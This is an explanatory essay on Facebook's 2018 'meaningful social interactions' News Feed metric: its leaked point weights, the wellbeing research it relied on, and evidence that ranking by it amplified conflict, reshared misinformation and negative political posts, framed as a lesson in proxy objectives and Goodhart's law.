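# Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric as a proxy for wellbeing, and what it teaches about specifying objectives

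## What Facebook changed in 2018 and what it counted

In January 2018, Facebook introduced a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI). It is a weighted count of what people do with one another's posts: likes, emoji reactions, comments, reshares, messages and replies to event invitations, adjusted for how close the people involved are. Facebook reorganized its News Feed, the personalized list of posts users see when they open the site, to raise this count, and presented the change as good for users' wellbeing. By the end of that year, some of the company's researchers were warning that the new ranking rewarded outrage.

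The episode is a well-documented example of a common procedure, in which someone wants an outcome that is hard to measure, picks a number to stand in for it, and builds a system to raise that number. Designers of AI systems do much the same when they specify the reward for training a system, and they too sometimes get a high number without the outcome. It is harder to say how far the resemblance goes, because Facebook had commercial reasons for wanting more comments regardless of their effect on anyone's wellbeing, and its ranking system was not an agent with aims of its own.

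Most of what outsiders know about the formula comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, disclosed to American regulators and Congress in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz first reported on the metric in the Wall Street Journal, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). A month later, Metz added detail for CNN in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021). Gizmodo then published some of the papers online with Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but withheld two instalments of the internal series that explains the metric, so some of what is known about it still depends on what journalists chose to describe.

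### How a ranked feed works

Facebook's feed was once chronological, but by 2010 the company was ordering it with a short formula called EdgeRank. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains that an item's priority rose with the user's affinity for the person who posted it and with a weight for the type of item, and fell as the item aged. Engineers set the weights by hand, based on their own sense of what people find engaging, and gave photos, for example, more weight than text. Machine learning later replaced most of that guesswork.

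*How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes the newer system from inside the company, using an imaginary user named Juan as an example. When Juan opens the app, the system gathers every post that his friends, groups and Pages (the public profiles of businesses, publishers and celebrities) have made since his last visit. It adds older posts he hasn't seen, and posts he has seen that his friends have since discussed. A typical user has more than a thousand candidate posts. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500, so that there is time to run heavier neural networks on the posts that remain. Those networks predict how likely Juan is to take each of several actions on each post, such as liking it or commenting on it. The system combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. A final pass breaks up monotonous runs,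 such as several videos in a row.

The combining step is a weighted sum. Social Media Today reproduced the formula from Facebook's own engineering account, and without its subscripts for person, post and time it reads

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

where V is the value of the post to this user, each Y is the prediction for one kind of action, and each w is the weight on that action. Some invented numbers show how much the weights matter. Say Juan has a 20% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of writing a long comment on it, and say a like has a weight of 1 and a long comment a weight of 30. The like then adds 0.2 to the score and the comment adds 0.6. The comment is ten times less likely and contributes three times as much. Real probabilities tend to be smaller still: on most platforms, according to Narayanan, a user engages with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them.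 Ranking is therefore largely a comparison of small chances, and the weights settle which small chances count.

*Engagement* is the usual word for these recorded actions, such as liking, commenting or resharing. Platforms rank by it because they can measure it for every post almost at once. A company may care about revenue, whether people come back next year, or even civic life, but an algorithm can't use those goals directly to choose whether to show Juan the dog photo or the running video at 8:15 this morning.

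### The announcement

On 11 January 2018 Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to interact with friends about and show those higher. It would also put posts from friends and family ahead of public content from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the reason was wellbeing, citing research that found interacting with other people was better for users than passively consuming media, especially video. Hagey and Horwitz quote his warning that he expected time on the site "and some measures of engagement" to fall. On an earnings call later that month, covered in TRT World's *Facebook booming even as time spent on it drops*, he told investors that Facebook had already cut use of the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos,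 and that the service could be "good for people's well-being and for society overall".

### The points

Facebook already used reactions, comments and shares to rank posts before 2018. Mosseri acknowledged this in the announcement, and a company spokeswoman later told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change". The company added an official metric that gave each kind of action a fixed weight. An internal note of 21 December 2017 listed the weights for the first half of 2018. Staff had settled on them in little more than a month, with the help of surveys and experiments.

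| Action | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no text added | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 (accounts differ) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz reports that an RSVP to an event counted for 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Neither article explains the discrepancy. It matters little here, because the case mainly concerns comments, reshares and reactions.

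To count as "significant", a comment, message or reshare needed "at least 5+ unique tokens", according to the December note as Metz quotes it. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a picture or a video. A token is a unit of text, roughly a word, so "So happy for you both" and "You people should be ashamed" would each have earned the full 30 points as a comment. "Congratulations!" would have been too short for the full score, but short comments apparently still earned something, since *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of reporting by the Washington Post, gives a range of 15 to 30 points depending on length. All emoji reactions earned the same number of points at launch, so an angry face counted for as much as a heart.

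Facebook then scaled the points by the relationship between the people interacting, for instance the writer of a post and a person commenting on it. Metz reports a multiplier of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, and gives no figure for friends. The whole count for a post is thus

MSI = the sum, over all interactions, of (points for the action × multiplier for the relationship).

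The multipliers are the part of the formula closest to the announcement. Narayanan points out that a system built purely to predict engagement would not need them, because if people engage more with their friends' posts, the models will learn that from the data. He reads the multipliers as an attempt to hand-code a preference for friends and family, even if it reduced short-term engagement. But the reduction for strangers was small compared with the differences in points between types of interaction. A stranger's significant comment still earned 9 points. If friends' interactions counted in full, that equaled nine likes from friends, and even a stranger's angry reaction, at 1.5 points, outscored a friend's like.

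### A score for teams and a forecast for readers

Facebook used MSI as a metric to judge its teams and their product changes. MSI also shaped the predictions used to order each user's feed.

The December 2017 note shows the first use. According to Metz, it records that News Feed "decided to goal on meaningful interactions" the month before. To "goal on" a number is company jargon for making it the one a team has to raise. Such a metric adds up comments and reactions that people have already made, so the company can compare the totals for two groups of users who saw different versions of the product. Ranking has to use forecasts instead, because Juan has not yet done anything with the posts that the system is about to show him.

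Both uses appear in an internal Facebook document, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*. A team working on countries at risk of violence planned a month-long test of three ways to slow the spread of inflammatory posts, with 3% of users across the three treatments and 1% as a control group. One treatment removed "Downstream Share MSI" from the ranking, a model that predicts the comments and shares a post will gather through a chain of reshares. The results the team planned to check included "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions", so the test would measure how removing one MSI prediction from the ranking affected total MSI.

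A 2018 experiment shows more clearly that MSI was a measurement as well as a way of sorting posts. Facebook gave some users a feed close to chronological order, and *Ranking by engagement* (2023) reports that their MSI fell by about 20%, while the time they spent on the site was down 3% after ten days. This suggests that most of the count didn't depend on ranking, at least over a short test.

It is less certain how closely the ranking weights matched the metric's weights. Narayanan treats MSI as the ranking score itself, calculated by multiplying the predicted probability of each action by its weight in the leaked table, adding the results, and adjusting for the user's affinity to the poster. He calls this his "best understanding", based on public statements and the Haugen documents. It is a sensible reconstruction, since a team that has to raise a weighted count would naturally rank posts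 by the expected value of that count. The real ranking certainly included other factors. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes a boost of up to 600 times for live video, and cuts of 50 to 90 percent to the scores of posts that the company deemed harmful, and neither appears among the MSI weights. In a later description of the feed, Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, says it uses more than 100 prediction models, one of which estimates how likely a user is to "meaningfully interact" with a post. The company has revised the weights repeatedly since 2018. Users can now also type what they want to see, but according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), its systems still infer people's interests from what they like, comment on and watch, among thousands of other signals.

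### Two posts and their scores

An invented example shows what the count rewards. It uses the launch weights and assumes a multiplier of 1 for friends.

A woman posts a photo of her family, and it gets 40 likes and five significant comments from friends. Each like counts for 1 point and each significant comment for 30, so the post scores 40 + 150 = 190 points.

A Page's provocative political post gets 10 likes, 40 angry reactions and 30 significant comments, all from strangers. Before the discount for strangers, it scores 10 + (40 × 5) + (30 × 30) = 10 + 200 + 900 = 1,110 points. Multiplying by 0.3 reduces the score to 333.

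The political post still easily outscores the photo after losing 70% of its points. With the same likes and angry faces but fifteen comments instead of thirty, it would have scored 198, still more than the photo. If the people arguing had belonged to the same group as the poster, the multiplier would have been 0.5 and the post would have scored 555.

These totals are what the metric would record across everyone who saw the two posts, so they don't determine the order of any one person's feed. If the system predicts that a cousin will comment on the photo and scroll past the political post, the cousin may well see the photo first. The totals also depend on how many people see each post, and a public post can reach far more people than a family photo shared with friends.

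The *target* is the outcome that someone wants, in this case users' social wellbeing. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands in for the target, here the MSI count. Suppose the photo left the woman feeling that her friends had remembered her, and the political post left thirty people angrier. The photo then did better on the target, but the political post did better on the proxy, by 333 to 190. Both scores would be the same if the strangers had had a useful argument and the comments under the photo had been written out of duty.

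An *objective function* is the formula whose value a system is designed to maximize. Lada and colleagues use the term for the score the feed computes for Juan. They name the primary objective as long-term value to the user, but the system cannot observe this while it is sorting posts, so in practice it maximizes the weighted sum of predicted actions. In the example, it would rank the photo and the political post by the predicted points from each reader.

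*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high values of the proxy. Facebook would have applied almost none if it had only recorded 190 and 333 and left every feed in date order. Ranking applies some, because it shows Juan the few posts with the highest expected scores out of a thousand candidates. Judging teams by the total applies more, because people then look for product changes that raise it. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people optimize the proxy.

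## What the count was supposed to stand for

Facebook's public case for MSI started from research on wellbeing and ended with a new way of ranking posts. To get from one to the other, a reader has to accept four claims:

1. Active use of the site with people one is close to, such as commenting and messaging, improves wellbeing, while passive use, such as scrolling and reading, harms it.
2. The acts in the formula, above all comments and reshares, are signs of that kind of active use.
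3. More of these acts means more wellbeing.
4. This remains true when Facebook arranges the feed in order to produce them.

The company argued at length for the claim about active and passive use, and had much less to say in public about the rest.

### Does active use make people happier?

A month before the announcement, Facebook's director of research, David Ginsberg, and one of its research scientists, Moira Burke, set out the evidence on social media and wellbeing in *Hard Questions* (2017), published on the company's own site. They concluded that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. Interacting with people you care about can do you good, while watching others without interacting may make you feel worse.

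Their best evidence of harm was a University of Michigan experiment reported in *Passive Facebook usage undermines affective well-being* (Verduyn and colleagues, 2015). The researchers randomly assigned students to spend ten minutes either reading Facebook or using it to post or talk to friends. By the end of the day, the readers were in a worse mood. In a second study, the researchers asked people at intervals during ordinary days what they were doing and how they felt (a method called experience sampling). Passive use again led to a drop in mood, which the researchers traced to envy. Random assignment makes the experiment stronger causal evidence than the surveys. It is evidence that reading does harm, but it doesn't show that posting made anyone feel better.

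Some of the other studies that Ginsberg and Burke cite fit the distinction badly. In one, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, yet MSI counts likes, though for only one point each. In another, stressed students at Cornell felt better about themselves after scrolling through their own profiles for five minutes. Ginsberg and Burke list this among the benefits, even though scrolling is passive, because the students were looking back at old photos and friends' comments.

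Facebook's evidence for the benefits of active use came mainly from Burke's own work with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* (Kraut and Burke, 2015) describes a study of 1,927 Facebook users who answered three surveys a month apart. The researchers combined the answers with counts of each person's activity from Facebook's servers, then tested whether what people did during a month predicted a change in their wellbeing, given how they had felt at the start. Users who received more one-to-one communication from close friends (private messages, comments, wall posts) reported gains in social support and happiness, and less loneliness. Contact with acquaintances, reading other people's updates and broadcasting one's own predicted no such improvement. Written comments from close friends predicted more improvement than likes did.

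In their article, Kraut and Burke call the effects large. About 60 more comments from close friends were associated with a rise in perceived social support as big as the one that follows a death in the family, when friends and relatives offer help. But in *Online or offline*, a post on Facebook's research site, Burke and Kraut (2016) call the effects "all pretty small". They report that life satisfaction, positive mood, social support and loneliness each improved by 1–3% among people who received about 50 more comments than average from close friends. Both descriptions can be right, since wellbeing barely changes from month to month and even major events shift it only a little. The two accounts conflict on which outcomes improved. The article reports improvements in depression, stress and negative mood, while the post reports no change in any of the three. Both report that social support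 and loneliness improved.

Kraut and Burke acknowledge limits in the design. The study was observational, so an illness or a house move during the month could have changed both a person's wellbeing and how much their friends wrote to them. An earlier study, *Growing Closer on Facebook* (Burke and Kraut, 2014), makes it less likely that the comments merely reflected offline contact. It found that communication on the site was associated with changes in how close people felt to their friends, even after accounting for contact in person, by phone and by email. More important for MSI, the wellbeing study did not analyse content, so the researchers knew that a close friend had written a comment but not what it said.

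So the finding in favour of active use applied only to messages that a close friend writes to one specific person. "Active use" is a much broader category, and most later researchers tested the broader category. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, reviewed 40 survey-based studies published from 2017 to 2021. They treated wellbeing (such as happiness) and ill-being (such as depressive symptoms) as separate outcomes, and counted an association as support only if it was larger than "very small", which for most studies meant a correlation of at least 0.10.

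| Prediction | Associations that support it |
|---|---|
| More active use goes with more wellbeing | 22 of 56 (39%) |
| More active use goes with less ill-being | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| More passive use goes with less wellbeing | 7 of 46 (15%) |
| More passive use goes with more ill-being | 15 of 34 (44%) |

Valkenburg and colleagues also doubt that the distinction between active and passive use is coherent. Likes and comments are among the most common activities on social media, yet equal numbers of studies classed them as active and as passive. When researchers grouped activities based on the data, likes and comments fell about equally into both groups. The distinction is also conceptually muddled. Active use is supposed to help because it brings in support and kind replies, but people benefit from a kind reply by reading it, which is passive use.

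This seriously weakens the broad claim but does less damage to the narrow one, because the review left out loneliness and social support, the outcomes on which Kraut and Burke's evidence is most consistent. The surveys it covers also measured how much time people spent on each type of use, without regard to content.

A larger meta-analysis, Godard and Holtzman's *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*, did include social support. It pooled 141 studies of about 145,000 people and found that most correlations were below 0.10. The clearest exception was the correlation of 0.34 between active use and support received online. Active use correlated with wellbeing at 0.15, so differences in active use account for about 2% of the differences in wellbeing between people. It also correlated with symptoms of anxiety at 0.12, so more active users tended to be slightly more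 anxious.

For a later study, *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation*, Godard (2025) surveyed 495 young adults 21 times over a week. Active use was associated with feeling more connected to others on social media, and feeling connected was associated with better mood, both at the time and later. The strength of these links varied from person to person. If the feeling of connection is what matters, a count of interactions measures it only indirectly, and less closely for some people than for others.

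Researchers have not abandoned the distinction between active and passive use. *How active and passive social media interaction influence psychological wellbeing* (2026), a study of Chinese young adults, still reports that active use is associated with higher wellbeing and passive use with lower. But in *Beyond Active-Passive*, published the same year, Meier, Ellison, Valkenburg and colleagues called for the field to move past the distinction. Most of this research was not available to Facebook in 2017. It had decent evidence then that written messages from close friends bring a small benefit, and that finding has held up better than the general rule Facebook drew from it.

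### How Facebook chose the weights

A count that followed this evidence closely would have covered little besides messages and comments between close friends. MSI covered far more, so Facebook had to decide how much weight to give a like relative to a comment or a reshare. Metz describes a December 2017 note on how staff set these weights.

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive". How meaningful people found an interaction depended more on who it was with than on its type. This agrees well with Kraut and Burke, and staff used the answers to adjust the multipliers for relationships. But the type of interaction still affected the score more than closeness did. A significant comment counted thirty times as much as a like, and the multiplier for a close friend would have had to be 9 for closeness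 to matter as much.

The formula reflects users' answers about reshares even less. Many users placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. Yet at launch, even a reshare with no added text counted for more than a like. Facebook may have chosen this weighting because the sharer's friends might go on to talk about the post.

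Staff also drew on experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. To see how such results can become weights, suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra like leads a person to write 0.001 more posts over the next few weeks, and one extra comment leads them to write 0.03 more. A comment would then get 0.03 / 0.001 = 30 times the weight of a like. The real weights did not come from a single calculation like this. According to Metz, the process also involved surveys, trial and error, and human judgment.

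An experiment of this kind can show what gets people to post, but not what makes them happier. Kraut and Burke had found no gain in wellbeing from broadcasting one's own content, and Ginsberg and Burke wrote that same month that simply broadcasting status updates "wasn't enough". More posts could still help indirectly, by giving close friends something to reply to, but the experiments did not test this.

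Metz also interviewed outside researchers, who found other gaps. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a nonprofit research group, noted that the document doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst questioned whether one idea of the site fits every country. He said people in Myanmar treat Facebook more as a news service than as a place for friends. A survey in five large countries could easily miss this difference.

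### Four possible targets

The evidence from 2017 and 2018 points to four targets that MSI might have been a proxy for. The announcement was about wellbeing, but Zuckerberg also described the goal as interactions that users themselves report as meaningful. The feedback experiments were about original posting. Retention, or whether users keep coming back, is a fourth candidate, because Metz reports that Facebook was worried in late 2017 about people commenting, liking and resharing less than before. When staff reviewed MSI in November 2019, they judged it "beneficial for most metrics", including the number of people using Facebook each day.

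A user who gets warm comments from friends may feel better, call the exchange meaningful, post more and come back the next day. But these effects don't always occur together. Suppose a woman posts that she has had a terrible week. A friend sees the post and phones her, they talk for an hour, and she goes to bed without opening Facebook again. She feels better and, if surveyed, would report a meaningful interaction that began on Facebook. But the call adds nothing to MSI and gives her no particular reason to post again, and Facebook loses an evening of use. If the friend had instead commented "Oh no, what happened this time?", the count would have gone up by 30, whether or not the woman felt any better.

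Zuckerberg's description of the metric would have included the phone call. *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, an article from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Facebook helped to fund, quotes him telling investors in early 2018 that Facebook would measure interactions "on the platform and off" that people "report to us as meaningful". He said that the company had for years asked a panel of thousands of people about the most meaningful content they had seen, and that it designed its systems to get to that "ground truth". In machine learning, ground truth means the answers that engineers treat as correct when they train or check a model. From these remarks, the article reconstructs a system that learns from survey answers to predict which interactions users will find meaningful, and ranks posts accordingly.

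In the leaked account, by contrast, staff asked people in general terms which kinds of feedback they valued, and the answers "helped validate" and "fine tune" what the company's data scientists had already found. After that the weights were fixed. Zuckerberg described a system in which the people involved decide whether an exchange was meaningful, but under the leaked formula a comment of five different words receives its points whatever they thought of it, and an interaction away from Facebook receives none.

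The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. The panel may have shaped other parts of the ranking, and Facebook did go back to users later. The documents that Cameron and colleagues published include one on using a survey about individual comments to evaluate changes to the metric. But checking a formula against a survey from time to time ties it to users' judgment much less closely than counting their judgments directly in the formula. Investors who heard the phrase "ground truth" would reasonably have pictured a formula that counted those judgments directly.

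### Three threads with the same score

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept in its name. Psychologists use the term for tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as depression. To judge a depression questionnaire, they check whether its scores agree with other evidence of depression, such as a clinician's diagnosis, and whether people who are merely tired get low scores. By the same standard, a count of meaningful social interactions should go up when people have more exchanges that mean something to them, and not just because they have more exchanges.

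MSI does crudely measure two things that have some connection with meaning. The minimum length for a significant comment measures effort, and the multiplier measures closeness. Kraut and Burke's results support including both. But the formula doesn't measure whether an exchange was kind or hostile. Three invented threads, scored with the launch weights and a multiplier of 1 for friends and family, show how much this omission matters.

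In the first thread, a man posts that his mother has died. Twenty friends write a sentence or two of condolence and thirty leave a sad face. At 30 points per comment and 5 per reaction, the thread scores (20 × 30) + (30 × 5) = 750.

In another thread, a woman mentions her late father's house, and her brother and two cousins argue about who should have inherited it. They write 25 comments between them, most of them long. The thread scores 750 (25 × 30).

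In another case, a teenager's clumsy joke reaches people she doesn't know. Eighty strangers write comments criticizing her, and another twenty leave an angry face. The thread scores 0.3 × [(80 × 30) + (20 × 5)] = 750.

The closeness multiplier helps somewhat, since it takes eighty strangers to match three angry relatives. But it doesn't distinguish the relatives from the mourners. It even raises the quarrel's score, because the people who can hurt each other most are often close.

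How bad a failure this is depends on what Facebook wanted to measure. A family quarrel about a dead father's house is meaningful in the ordinary sense of the word, and some of the people in it might say so in a survey. It might even ease the tension between them. The quarrel arguably belongs in a count of interactions that matter to people, but 750 points is a poor measure of the family's wellbeing that evening. The pile-on is a bad result by either standard, at least for the teenager.

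Emoji reactions were not a reliable way to tell kind interactions from unkind ones. They all earned the same points at launch, and their meaning depends on the setting. A sad face under a death notice is kind, but people in Myanmar take a "haha" reaction on a post that isn't funny as an insult, according to an internal note from December 2019 that Metz describes. The academic category of active use also includes both kind and unkind activity. *Effects of Social Media Use on Youth and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of earlier reviews, links active use with cyberbullying.

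Facebook's staff recognized at least part of the problem. One of the documents in Cameron and colleagues' collection describes a plan to stop bullying, excessive comments and "engagement bait" (posts written to attract comments and likes) from counting towards the metric. Such a filter would have excluded some of the pile-on, but probably not the family quarrel, which contained no slurs or threats.

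### More comments, and comments on demand

Even if every comment were kind, adding up points would be a rough way to measure wellbeing. A person's hundredth comment of the week counts as much as their first. The total is also the same whether fifty comments go to one popular user or to fifty people who seldom hear from anyone.

Equal scores also don't imply equal benefits. Fifty significant comments from close friends earn 1,500 points, and about that many comments were associated with the 1–3% improvements that Burke and Kraut reported in their 2016 post. About 167 significant comments from strangers would earn the same score, but there is no comparable evidence that these do any good. In a survey of 922 Americans that began in 2000, which Kraut and Burke also review, people who used the internet more to meet new people and spend time in groups of strangers became more depressed over the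 following six months. The internet has changed a good deal since then, so the result may not apply to Facebook comments, but it gives no reason to count comments from strangers as a benefit.

The claim with the least evidence is that comments keep their value when Facebook arranges the feed to produce them. A comment from an old friend may be valuable partly because it shows she was thinking of you. It might be just as welcome if she wrote it because a model predicted that she would reply and put your post at the top of her feed. Friendships often lapse because nothing prompts people to get in touch, and Facebook had been reminding people of their friends' birthdays for years. But a system designed to increase comments can also do so by showing people posts they can't resist correcting. Kraut and Burke studied comments that people wrote before MSI existed, so we can't tell from their data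 which kind of comment the new ranking will add.

The measure of closeness has the same problem. In an internal presentation from May 2018 that Cameron and colleagues published, an employee argued that ranking had changed what it means to add someone as a friend. When the feed hides dull posts, there is little downside to having a friend you don't care about, so friending someone shifts from "I care about you" to "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, though, a multiplier that favours friends reflects closeness less well as ranking improves, unless Facebook measures closeness in some other way.

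A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that before launching MSI the company ran three tests on subsets of users, with different strengths of the new scale, but she gave no results for wellbeing. The Partnership on AI article calls the lack of any public evaluation the biggest weakness of the effort, since the link between "meaningful interactions" and wellbeing was a deduction from earlier research. Critics were also guessing. *Facebook needs a Surgeon General's warning*, a commentary on the change, predicted that it would "not make users happier". Facebook could have measured the effect by giving two random groups of users different feeds for several months and asking both, at the start and at the end, how satisfied they were with their lives and how lonely they felt.

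## How ranking by the count favoured conflict, and how strong the evidence is

Facebook has never published a comparison of that kind. The leaked documents and later academic research deal mostly with conflict. Ranking by MSI could have put more conflict in front of people in three ways:

1. Selection: out of the posts already waiting for a user, the ranking moves up the ones likely to start an argument.
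2. Spread: reshares carry those posts to people who never chose to follow the author.
3. Supply: publishers and political parties see what does well and make more of it.

A company can test selection and spread by giving some of its users a different feed for a few weeks. It can't test supply that way, because a political party writes one set of posts for all its followers and won't soften them for the few thousand people in an experiment. The evidence on supply therefore comes mainly from the people who make the posts.

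### Posts that start arguments

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was going viral. His example, as Hagey and Horwitz describe it, was one of his own site's lists, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people who criticized BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. At the launch weights, 16,000 significant comments from strangers would have earned 16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points, though some were no doubt too short for the full score.

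Peretti had a commercial interest in the issue, since BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook and its traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13% lower than in the previous six months. But that November a Facebook researcher tested something close to his claim, in a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The researcher then looked at 13 other popular publishers and websites and, according to Metz, found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

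This is a correlation, and Metz gives no figure for its size. The comments may have pushed a post higher in people's feeds, so more people saw the link and clicked it. Or a divisive headline may attract both clicks and angry comments, however the feed is ordered.

Research from outside the company suggests that people respond more to conflict. Tulane University (2024) describes a study in which researchers showed political posts on Facebook to more than 500,000 Americans and found that posts against the viewer's politics drew more engagement. In The Washington Post, researchers who analysed nearly 3 million American tweets and Facebook posts reported that people shared posts about the opposing party about twice as often as posts about their own. Nearly all the posts about opponents were negative. If people comment on and share what they oppose, a system that sorts by expected comments and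 shares will rank it higher, even if nobody at the company wants an angrier feed.

Reason (2021) pointed out that Facebook also gave the "love" reaction more weight than a like, and that users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week, roughly 25 times as often as "angry" (429 million), so it would be wrong to conclude that the formula mostly rewarded anger. But those totals include personal posts about events such as weddings and births, while the data scientists who raised the alarm were worried about "important slices of public content, such as politics and news", where the ratio could be different. Nieman Lab (2019) found that "angry" dominated many pages, and that Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as anyone else, but added that this kind of content might have risen without any help from the algorithm.

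The count also gave extra influence to the people who commented most. In *Facebook Has a Superuser-Supremacy Problem*, Hindman, Lubin and Davis (2022) studied public activity on the 500 American pages with the most engagement. The top 1% of accounts produced 35% of the interactions, and the top 3% produced 52%. Of 219 accounts with at least 25 public comments, 68% had spread misinformation, posted spam, written bigoted comments or wished violence on people they saw as enemies. Some accounts repeated comments as short as "yes" dozens of times, which the researchers say greatly boosted MSI even though short comments scored lower.

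The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook* reports a sample of 52 million users and notes that the researchers had not yet submitted the work for peer review. The researchers chose the busiest pages, so their figures don't describe Facebook as a whole. MSI did not create the pattern. New Public's *Three billion people using one website… what could go wrong?*, a discussion of a later book by Horwitz, says staff could already see that the most prolific users were a small number of accounts posting edgier, more partisan content. Ranking by MSI gave those accounts more influence over other people's feeds. The models predict whether a user will comment on a post partly from how often others have engaged with it, so a few hundred people who argue all day can move a post up the feeds of people who never comment.

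Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly during the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Hagey and Horwitz report this but give no percentages. Users may have been reacting to more arguments in their feeds, or they may have missed the videos and news stories that Facebook had just cut back.

The change also did some good. According to one internal memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. This fits the research on close friends and suggests that the relationship multipliers improved the ranking. But in Hagey and Horwitz's account, the extra weight on comments and reshares did more harm than the multipliers did good.

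### Reshares

Suppose a politician's Page publishes an attack on a rival. Juan doesn't follow the Page, but he sees the post because his friend Ana follows the Page and reshares it. If Juan reshares it too, it reaches his friends, most of whom have never heard of the politician. Facebook's staff called a reshared post a "deep reshare" when the viewer was neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster.

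The formula encouraged such chains because Ana's reshare itself earned points. Downstream MSI, the forecast of comments and shares further along the chain, could also lift the post in Juan's feed. If the models predicted that Juan would reshare it without comment and that his friends would argue about it at length, the post would rank higher for him because of an argument he took no part in. The closeness multiplier may have added to the effect. If Facebook treated Ana as the author of her reshare, her friends' comments under it avoided the discount for strangers that applied on the politician's own Page.

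In internal memos quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". This alone shows only that people reshare such content, which they might do in any feed. But Facebook also tested changes to the ranking. In early tests, reducing the role of downstream MSI for posts about civic and health topics helped to limit the spread of false content, and the company made that change in spring 2020.

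Facebook's plan for the *Big Levers* experiment, the month-long test in countries at risk of violence, cites more results of this kind. Two of the three proposed measures were to slow down posts moving quickly along a chain of reshares and to reduce the distribution of reshares of reshares. According to the plan, both had "proven effects" on misinformation and inflammatory content. A colleague asked in the comments whether the evidence on chain length came only from the United States. Someone replied that the company had already made the change in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen inflammatory content fall there.

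None of these measures depends on what a post says. If false or inflammatory posts become rarer when Facebook curbs reshares in general, reshare chains had been helping those posts spread. This is better causal evidence than the memos on toxicity, although the plan doesn't give effect sizes. For the third measure, removing downstream MSI, the plan claims a proven effect only on misinformation. The documents are therefore stronger evidence that this part of the formula spread falsehoods than that it spread anger.

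In a later, more drastic test, academics working with Meta removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds during the 2020 US election. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the share of political content in those feeds fell by nearly 20%, and that of political news by more than half. Content from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6% of the average feed, fell by 30.6%. The participants also ended up knowing less about the news. Reshares evidently carried a lot of political content, including some that kept people informed. The reported results don't show how much of the political content was hostile.

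### What publishers and parties did

Peretti's email was also about the supply of content. He told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and that the ranking rewarded junk science, extremely disturbing news and gross images as well as racial division. The November 2018 memo predicted that some publishers would respond to these incentives by doing the right thing, and that others would maximize profit at the expense of their audience's wellbeing.

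The most detailed evidence comes from politics. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote up what European political parties had told them about the 2018 change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). In Spain, parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but said "you use what works". Parties also said that engagement with their positive and policy posts had fallen sharply.

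The report described complaints about policy as well as tone. According to a passage quoted in CBS News' *European political parties complained*, parties felt that the change was leading them into more extreme positions. The Facebook researchers had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

Parties in several countries gave similar accounts and admitted to conduct that reflected badly on them, which makes the accounts somewhat more credible. Still, the report contains claims rather than measurements. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and there is no sign that anyone counted the posts. Parties also had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigning. The European Parliament elections were less than two months away, and campaigns often get nastier as a vote approaches.

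Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish social and political debate rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, before MSI existed, and the clashes alone could explain much of the rise.

Political scientists compared posts by local branches of the two main US parties. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that total shares of local Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought Facebook's ranking might be responsible, but said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm. The shift began towards the end of 2018, many months after the January announcement. The study measured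 which party's posts people shared, not whether the posts had become more negative.

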